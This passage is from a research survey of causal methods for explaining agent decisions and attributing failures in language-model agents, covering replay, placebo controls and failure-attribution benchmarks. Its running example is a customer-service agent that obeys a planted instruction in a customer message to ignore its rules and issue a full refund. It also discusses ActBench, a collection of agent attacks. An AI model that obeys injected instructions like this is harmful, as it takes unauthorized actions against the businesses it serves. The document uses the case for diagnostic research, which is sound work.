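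The method needs a complete probabilistic causal model, and even a flexible one such as a neural network still needs assumptions. Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that many mechanisms can fit the same data equally well. For the robot, the unknown is x, the probability of a context in which it would fall on either route. An analyst who considers every x from 0 to 0.1 equally likely would get an average probability of necessity of 0.83, but couldn't check that average with any number of further runs.

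### Why the robot chose the ramp

It is easier to explain why the robot was on the ramp than why it fell, because an engineer can inspect and repeat the robot's planning computation. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) give the fullest treatment of the first question in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, a *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* article that extends their 2022 paper. They state that their explanations cannot account for why an action with uncertain results had the result it did.

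They build two structural causal models of an MDP to explain why the policy picks a particular action in a particular state.

- In the first model, the possible causes are state factors, the variables that make up a state, such as position or battery charge. The rewards, transition probabilities and policy stay fixed. An explanation has the form "I did this because of something true of my present situation."
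- In the second, the possible causes are the rewards R, the transition probabilities T and the values V of the states. The equations are those the planner solves, V(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′)[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], where γ is the weight on future rewards. An explanation has the form "I did this because of something true of the world."

Suppose the delivery robot gets a reward of 10 for arriving by the ramp, the quicker route, 6 for arriving by the corridor, and 0 for falling. The expected reward is 0.7 × 10 = 7 for the ramp and 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 for the corridor, so the robot takes the ramp. If the reward for arriving by the ramp were only 7, the ramp's expected reward would be 4.9 and the robot would take the corridor. The reward for speed is therefore a cause of the choice.

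The corridor's fall probability is also a cause, but only under a contingency. Removing the risk alone would raise the corridor's value to 6, still less than the ramp's 7. If we also lower the reward for a quick delivery to 8, the ramp is worth 5.6. That is more than the corridor's 5.4 with the risk but less than its 6 without it, so removing the risk now changes the choice. Because this requires changing one other variable, the corridor's risk has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, compared with 1 for the reward for speed.

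The exact method arranges the variables in layers, with the chosen action at one end and rewards further in the future at the other. It finds the causes of the action in the nearest layer, then the causes of those causes, and so on. This requires a graph without loops. If the task has a fixed number of steps, giving each step its own copy of the states removes loops without changing the causes. For tasks without a fixed end, Nashed and colleagues cut off the graph after a chosen number of steps and delete the links that run the wrong way, which makes the results approximate.

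They also provide an algorithm, Mean RESP, that scores candidates directly. For each contingency, it first checks that the contingency alone leaves the action unchanged. It then counts how many alternative values of the candidate change the action and divides that count by one plus the size of the contingency. The score is an average of these results. It is above zero only for causes under the 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition without its minimality condition.

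When there are too many contingencies to check, a Monte Carlo version samples them at random. It never returns a false cause, but it can miss a real one. If the true score is ρ, the probability of a miss after n samples is at most (1 − ρ)ⁿ. With 100 samples, this bound is 0.6 per cent for a score of 0.05 and 37 per cent for a score of 0.01.

One of their examples shows how such an explanation can expose a badly designed objective. A robot can travel to several goals and stop for repairs on the way. When each repair subtracts 1 from its total reward, the rewards at two of the goals are causes of its turning left at a junction, with scores of 0.55 and 0.30. When each repair adds 2 instead, the robot still turns left, but only the first of those rewards is a cause. The robot now plans to stay at the repair station and get repaired repeatedly, so the other goal no longer matters.

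In timing tests on a lunar-lander task, the exact version of Mean RESP became much slower as the number of state factors grew, while sampling remained fast and accurate. Nashed and colleagues also compared the 2001 and 2005 definitions of cause with a method based on Shapley values, using 60 states from each of four tasks. The leading causes differed by roughly 10 to 20 per cent on average. The explanation a user gets for an action may therefore depend on which definition the programmer chose.

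An earlier approach does not need access to the planner's model. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) uses an action influence model, a causal graph in which each link belongs to an action. Its main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine state variables. For instance, the number of barracks affects the number of soldiers only through the action of training soldiers. A person draws the graph, and a program estimates its equations while the agent learns to play.

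To explain an action, the method follows the links from the action to the variables that bring reward, and reports only the first and last steps. To explain why the agent did not do something else, it compares the chain for the action taken with the chain for the alternative and reports the differences. For example, its explanation for why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks is that the agent needs more depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings. The agent had one depot in this case, and the method compared this with a situation in which it had three.

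The explanations are only as good as the graph and equations. Madumal and colleagues tested these by using them to predict the agent's next action in six tasks. Using the best version for each task, they predicted correctly 95 per cent of the time in StarCraft II but only 57 per cent for a walking robot.

### What people made of the explanations

Madumal and colleagues also showed 120 people the StarCraft II agent playing, gave them explanations of its behaviour, and asked them to predict what it would do. People given the causal explanations predicted better and were more satisfied than those given the baseline explanations. The effect on trust was not statistically significant.

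In the first of two studies by Nashed and colleagues, 189 people watched three clips of a simulated car on a motorway. After each clip, they ranked seven explanations of the car's behaviour by how well each would help someone understand it. Four came from the causal method and three from earlier methods that use rules of thumb. People preferred the causal version whether the explanation was based on state factors, rewards or transition probabilities. They also ranked explanations based on the current state above those based on rewards or transition probabilities.

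The preference may partly reflect how much information the explanations contained. In one example, an older method explained a move to the right only by the car being in the left lane. The causal method added that a collision was two seconds away and that the right lane was empty. Almost anyone would prefer the fuller explanation, whatever theory of causation produced it. The study also measured which explanations people thought would help, whereas the StarCraft II study tested whether people could predict the agent's actions.

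The second study divided 199 people into passengers, who could only watch, and drivers, who could signal that they wanted to take over. Both groups rated how explanations affected their trust and understanding, and whether an explanation was necessary. Only explanations that referred to future states got significantly different ratings from the two groups. Ratings of trust, understanding and necessity were positively correlated (0.50 to 0.77), and the researchers found no effect of age, gender or driving habits.

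Drivers requested control least often after explanations based on the current state and most often after those based on rewards. So an explanation can change what a person does, but the study did not measure whether taking over would have been the right decision. Nashed and colleagues warn that self-reported trust is an unreliable measure and that the clips were not very realistic. None of these studies tested explanations of why an action turned out badly.

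### Whether the agent was aiming at the outcome

How we should judge an agent depends partly on why it acted. A car that hits a pedestrian by accident and one that steers at the pedestrian may cause the same injury. A learned policy contains no written goal that would distinguish the two cases. Khan (2022), in *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States*, traces behaviour to an agent's goals and beliefs, but in a logic where the modeller has stated them.

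Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, look for evidence of intention in the policy itself. They compare the agent with the best and worst it could have done towards the event. Let P_π(s) be the probability that the agent's policy brings about the event from state s, and let P_max(s) and P_min(s) be the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy in a comparison set can achieve. They define two quantities:

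- the scope of agency, σ(s) = P_max(s) − P_min(s), which measures how much the agent's choices matter;
- the intention-quotient, ρ(s) = (P_π(s) − P_min(s)) / σ(s), which is 1 if the agent did all it could to bring the event about and 0 if it did all it could to avoid it.

For a whole run, σ is the average over its states, and ρ is an average that gives more weight to states with more scope. In their case study, a run with σ of at least 0.5 counts as evidence of intention if ρ is at least 0.75, and as evidence against it if ρ is at most 0.25. Any other run is inconclusive.

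At the fork, the delivery robot that always takes the ramp has an intention-quotient of (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.3 − 0.1) = 1, which means that no policy available to it would make a fall more likely. But its scope of agency is only 0.2, so the result is inconclusive.

In the case study, a car hit a pedestrian at a crossing on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocked the view. The car's quotient on this run was 0.73, but its scope was only 0.18, because by then it could do little to change the outcome. To gather more evidence, the method generates similar scenarios and checks how the same policy would behave in them. Cano Córdoba and colleagues varied the slipperiness of the road, the caution of the pedestrian and the presence of the truck. These scenarios, which they call counterfactual, change the situation rather than the agent's action on the original run.

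They compared three driving policies, adding five scenarios at a time until the result was conclusive or they had analysed about 100.

| Policy | Scenarios | Intention-quotient | Scope of agency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| 2 | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Inconclusive |
| 3 | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

Stopping as soon as the result is conclusive could bias borderline cases towards a verdict, because a quotient or scope near a threshold may cross it by chance. The first and third policies have quotients well away from the thresholds, but both stopped when their scope had barely reached 0.5.

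Telling an aim from a side effect is harder. Suppose the robot's reward for a quick delivery is 30 and the ramp's fall probability is 0.8. The robot takes the ramp because it is worth 0.2 × 30 = 6, more than the corridor's 5.4. The robot's quotient is 1 and its scope is 0.7, which counts as evidence that it intends to fall. But it is only trying to be quick, and would prefer the ramp even more strongly if there were no risk of falling.

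This verdict disappears if the analyst compares the robot only with policies that take the quicker route, because they all have the same fall probability and the scope is 0. Cano Córdoba and colleagues restrict the comparison more mildly, by excluding cars that stop with no pedestrian within 15 metres. They also acknowledge that a policy doesn't reveal what the agent believed, so they claim only incomplete evidence of intention. A car that misjudged the road could have the same quotient as one that ignored the pedestrian.

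## Testing causes by rerunning a language-model agent

Most of the methods above need a model with known or estimated probabilities. Nobody can write down a transition table for a customer-service agent built on a large language model, because its state is the whole text of its work so far. But the agent is software, so an engineer can often return it to any step of a failed run and let it continue from there.

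Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives an example. A customer's message contains a planted instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. To test whether the decision caused the refund, an engineer can:

1. keep everything before the decision as it was;
2. replace the decision with a different one;
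3. let the agent choose its later steps for itself;
4. compare the outcome with the original one.

The later actions can change in response here, as they could when we reran the robot's policy after changing its route. The result also depends partly on chance again, because a language model usually draws each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same replacement can work on one try and fail on the next.

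### One success in three tries

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, May 2026) cites Halpern and Pearl as its inspiration. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposes three slightly corrected versions. The step's causal responsibility score is 1 if at least one version turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. If several work, the method keeps the one closest to the original wording as the repair.

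In a deterministic system, a score of 1 would show that the step was a but-for cause, because the but-for test also requires only one alternative that removes the outcome. A score of 0 would be less conclusive, because all three proposed alternatives might have been poor.

The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7 per cent.

| Task | Failed runs | Repaired | How the outcome was checked |
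|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 330 | 52.4% | Predicted by a language model |
| Python programming (MBPP) | 488 | 41.2% | Program run on its tests |
| Web search questions (SealQA Hard) | 146 | 21.9% | Predicted by a language model |
| Medical browsing (MedBrowseComp) | 335 | 44.5% | Predicted by a language model |

Proposed repairs were tested by running them only in the programming task. The prompt that asked for repairs also contained the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Without the answer, the share of repairs that worked fell from 63 to 41 per cent on the web search questions and from 65 to 59 per cent on medical browsing, but rose from 54 to 61 per cent in programming. A step can therefore look like a cause because its replacement gave the agent information it never had.

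A step can also score 1 by chance, even if the replacement changes nothing that matters. If each continuation succeeds with probability q, the step scores 1 with probability 1 − (1 − q)³ over three tries. For example, if the delivery robot took the ramp and fell, we can "replace" taking the ramp with taking the ramp. The robot then arrives with probability 0.7 on each try, so the step scores 1 with probability 0.973. Replacing the ramp with the corridor raises this only to 0.999.

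Long runs make the problem worse. Even if q is only 0.035, the probability that at least one of ten harmless steps in a run scores 1 is about 0.66, assuming the tries are independent.

Bonagiri and colleagues report no control in which the agent repeats its original step, so we can't tell how many repairs were due to chance. Chance should matter least when the replaced step is a finished program, because only the tests follow it. They report that between 68 and 84 per cent of the steps scored 1 had a replacement that reversed the outcome. By their definition this should be 100 per cent, so some replacements that worked once may have failed a second check.

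### How often a second try succeeds anyway

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured the effect of luck on 536 failures by teams of language-model agents doing web tasks. Restarting the task up to three times, with no guidance, fixed 6.9 per cent of the failures. Luck could also turn a success into a failure, as 39 of 54 successful runs failed at least once in three reruns.

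A rerun can succeed even when nothing has been repaired. In one task, the agents had to work out how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, and they never found the weather records. On a rerun they gave 30 per cent as their answer, based on general historical patterns, and the grader accepted it. Luan and colleagues resumed failed runs at a suspicious step with an instruction about the apparent fault. This fixed 20.2 per cent of failures in a single try, compared with 3.7 per cent when they resumed at a random step without evidence of a fault.

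*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measures how often a rerun succeeds by luck and subtracts that rate. It runs five continuations with the replacement and five with a placebo, which repeats the agent's own action at the same step. The causal repair score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the placebo. For the robot, taking the corridor scores 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, and repeating the ramp scores 0.

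Canale and Soulis tested agents that handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock in a simulated online shop. They used 62 failures that the agents had tended to repeat on fresh attempts. Even so, repeating the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step led to success in 27.7 per cent of continuations. At the first irreversible action, such as a refund, the figure was 3.5 per cent, partly because they had excluded runs that often recovered from there. If q were 0.277 at some step, a useless replacement would receive a causal responsibility score of 1 about 62 per cent of the time.

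Luck may matter more as agents improve. Canale and Soulis also tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, which passed 92 per cent of its tasks at the first attempt. Only three of its failures recurred on fresh attempts, and with the placebo the agent succeeded on those tasks 60, 80 and 80 per cent of the time.

In one failed run, the agent had issued the refunds but not sent the customer a complete e-mail. Seven of the 13 language models tested as diagnosers proposed a new e-mail that led to success in all five continuations, compared with one in five for the placebo. Another model changed the refund just before the e-mail, and none of the continuations succeeded, compared with three in five for the placebo. The causal repair of that change was therefore −60 percentage points. The causal responsibility score cannot be negative, so this harmful change would score the same as one that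 made no difference.

### The step at which the agent committed itself

Shah's method, published in June 2026, compares distributions of outcomes instead of looking for one success. The basic test keeps the run up to a step, draws that step again from the same model, and lets the agent continue many times. The step's effect is the difference between the observed outcome and the average over these continuations, with a confidence interval. An engineer can also force a particular action, change what a tool returned, edit the earlier history, or switch to another model.

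Redrawing a step also redraws everything after it. An irrelevant greeting at the start can therefore seem to have caused the refund, because redrawing it gives the agent another chance to decide differently. To avoid this, Shah chooses the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Redrawing the decision to refund sometimes prevents the refund, but once the agent has decided, redrawing the tool call hardly ever does, so the decision is the point of commitment under this rule.

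The answer depends partly on the number of continuations. If redrawing a late step rescues one run in 20, then 20 continuations would rarely be enough to detect the effect, but 200 nearly always would. The rule also differs from the usual aim of failure attribution, which *DoVer* (2025) describes as finding the earliest decisive step. If an agent misreads a policy at step 3 and has a last chance to notice the mistake at step 9, the two approaches can give different answers.

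Redrawing has a more serious limitation when the model always makes the same mistake. The delivery robot's policy would choose the ramp every time, so any improvement would come from better luck on the ramp. The engineer can learn about the other action only by forcing the robot to take it. Probability-raising definitions have the same difficulty with an agent that never varies its action.

Testing one step at a time also misrepresents failures that need two mistakes. Shah tests this with an artificial model in which the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong, and the figures imply that each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn. If we keep both mistakes, failure is certain. If we keep one, its probability is 0.3, and if we redraw both, it is 0.09. Each step's Shapley value is the average of what it adds alone and what it adds to the other:

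½(0.3 − 0.09) + ½(1 − 0.3) = 0.455.

The program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for an irrelevant third. Its estimates added up to 0.909, close to the exact total of 0.91. Testing the steps separately would give 0.91 for the first, because redrawing the first step also redraws the second, and 0.7 for the second. Those two results add up to 1.61, far more than the total effect.

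Shah validated the method only on this model and on a three-step model with a single pivotal decision. The right answer was known in advance for both, which Shah considers essential for testing any such method. These tests provide no evidence about how accurate the method is on real agents.

### What a fresh continuation estimates

The success rate over fresh continuations estimates the probability of success given the history up to the changed step and an intervention on that step. This interventional probability is not conditioned on anything the original run revealed after that step, including how later chance events turned out. It is also a counterfactual probability if those events were irreducibly random, so that the original run contains no hidden information about how they would have turned out after the change.

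Beckers argues that the right way to understand language models is the "simple semantics", under which we find out what a model would have answered to another prompt by giving it that prompt. This follows from the rule that an observed run changes the probabilities only where the same direct causes recur. A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and the direct cause of each token is all the text before it. Once the prompt changes, the original causes never recur, so the model's ordinary probabilities apply to every token.

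This argument covers the language model but not necessarily its tools. Suppose a search service timed out at random on the original run, and the agent would have sent the same request after the change. If the service's state and the request are the only direct causes of its response, Beckers' rule implies that the service would have timed out again. In a fresh continuation, however, the same request might succeed.

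Beckers' rule also gives a different answer from the placebo comparison, because under the rule a repeated action leads to the real outcome again, which leaves no luck to subtract. For the robot's fall on the ramp, the rule gives the corridor a score of 0.9, whereas its causal repair is 0.2. For a fall after a choice between two identical corridors, the score is still 0.9 but the causal repair is 0, so an engineer looking for a mistake needs the causal repair.

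If the chance events reflect hidden noise instead, Tian and Pearl's bounds apply. They generally give a range for the counterfactual probability of success, but if the agent's own action always leads to failure from that point, both bounds equal the success rate with the replacement, whatever the noise model. In the e-mail case, one model made the agent look up an order nine steps earlier, and three of five continuations succeeded, against none of five with the placebo. If these rates were exact, the probability of necessity would be 0.6, but five failures can't show that failure was certain.

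### Reusing the same random numbers

A program that samples text can save and reuse its random numbers. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) do this with the Gumbel-max model. To generate a counterfactual, the program changes the input and adds the saved random numbers to the new scores of the possible next tokens. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the same procedure to generate counterfactual versions of students' writing.

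Suppose the customer-service agent issues a refund with probability 0.7 when it sees the planted instruction and 0.1 when it doesn't. In this run, it saw the instruction and issued the refund. With fresh sampling, the probability that it would have refused without the instruction is 0.9. If the two decisions share Gumbel noise, that probability is (0.7 − 0.1)/0.7, or about 0.86. If the program saved the random numbers from this run, reusing them without the instruction shows definitively whether the agent would have refused.

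Beckers objects that this method doesn't describe the program as it runs, because replacing the random-number generator its programmers chose with Gumbel sampling changes the program. Beckers adds that it also doesn't match the model the designers intended, which is a set of probabilities with no hidden noise. The method also requires access to the sampler, which the makers of most popular commercial models don't provide.

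The shared noise favours outputs close to the original one. Beckers accepts that this is useful for some purposes, such as comparing several models with fewer samples, but it is a drawback when looking for a small prompt change that would have led to a very different answer. Beckers also shows that an analyst can add a preference for close outputs to the simple semantics without assuming hidden noise.

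Sharing noise across an agent's longer runs is hard, even with full access. Shah notes that common random numbers would help separate a step's own effect from later randomness, but does not use them because the texts diverge. If the random numbers are assigned by position and a replacement is one token longer than the original, every later number applies to a different part of the text.

### How well judges do by reading alone

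In many diagnoses of failed agents, a person or a language model reads the transcript and names the step at fault, without rerunning the agent. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for this task. The best method named the right step about 14 per cent of the time. CausalFlow and Causal Agent Replay cite that figure, but later results are higher.

The table combines results from two papers published in October 2026, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026). The last column gives the accuracy of a simple rule or classifier that never compares one step with another.

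| Benchmark | Judge or method | Right step | Without comparing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-crafted systems | Best published | 28% | 12% |
| Who&When, algorithm-generated systems | Best published | 52% | 16% |
| Who&When Pro, text-game agent | GPT-4.1; Claude Sonnet 5; o3 | 59%; 57%; 56% | 100% |
| AFTraj | GPT-4.1; DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50%; 61% | 50% |
| Airline customer service (τ-bench) | Mistral-Small-24B | 41% | 88% |

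Scores such as the 100 per cent can be misleading. The benchmark's makers had inserted an error into each text-game run, and a classifier could recognise the altered step from its wording alone. The agent's recorded reasoning also stopped at that step in all but one of the 311 runs. Xu and Gao trained four judges on these labels, and all scored at least 99.7 per cent. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained judges' scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points, while the scores of judges without this training fell by at most 9.

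Always naming the last step works well on the airline runs for a different reason: most of these agents failed by giving up, and the labels for those failures mark the point where they gave up. Naagarajan and Streif used replay to look for a step after which the agent could no longer reach the goal. In a larger set of airline and retail runs, they found such a step in only 66 of 596 failures, and in the other 530 the choice of "decisive" step was a labelling convention.

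Newer models can often propose a useful correction after reading a transcript. In Canale and Soulis's test, causal repair ranged from 32 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 51 for Grok 4.7, though no pairwise difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Agreement with other models about the faulty step was a poor predictor of causal repair. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often, picking the other models' usual choice on 87 per cent of the failures, but ranked eighth of 13 in causal repair.

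### The case for running the counterfactual

Even a perfect score against labels would not establish causes if the labels came from reading transcripts. In their November 2026 position paper, *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a finished transcript is not enough to distinguish what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. They cite an earlier taxonomy of failures whose creators found that faulty checking of results was also frequent in successful runs.

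They found another example in ActBench, a collection of attacks on agents that other researchers had released. In it, 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks reached the agent through the response of an online service. That figure does not by itself show that service responses are especially dangerous, because 84.6 per cent of the labelled tasks used that route. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data show no clear difference between the routes.

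Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who blames something in an agent's history for what the agent did should either restore the agent at that point, change only that part of the history, and let it continue, or use a method already validated against such tests. The change needs care if the mistake also affected the world. For example, editing the delivery robot's log to record the corridor while the robot is still on the ramp would test a situation that could never have arisen.

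They also surveyed 41 papers on agent failures, using two language-model agents as classifiers. One classifier counted 22 papers that changed an agent's history or state during a run and then continued the run, and the other counted 13. The first found only one paper that restored a working intermediate state and continued the same agent, and the second found three. These counts are only a rough guide to the field, because the papers came from the researchers' own reading list and the classifiers read summaries instead of the papers.

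A restored state can also behave differently from the original if the saved version is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, and restored five copies of each. A fixed script, not a language model, chose the actions. The copies of each state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved states had left out the current position in the stream of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original run.

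The script retried each tool until it worked, so the final grade was the same in every case, and a check of final outcomes alone would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to report how closely a restored run matches the original, using a standard that suits the claim. Comparing success rates requires only that the distributions match, but a claim about what would have happened with the same luck requires exact replay.

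Exact replay may be impossible for a model that runs on another company's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent one such model identical requests with the same seed, and the responses differed in all four pairs they could compare. A model on a system they controlled reproduced all 34 of its responses.
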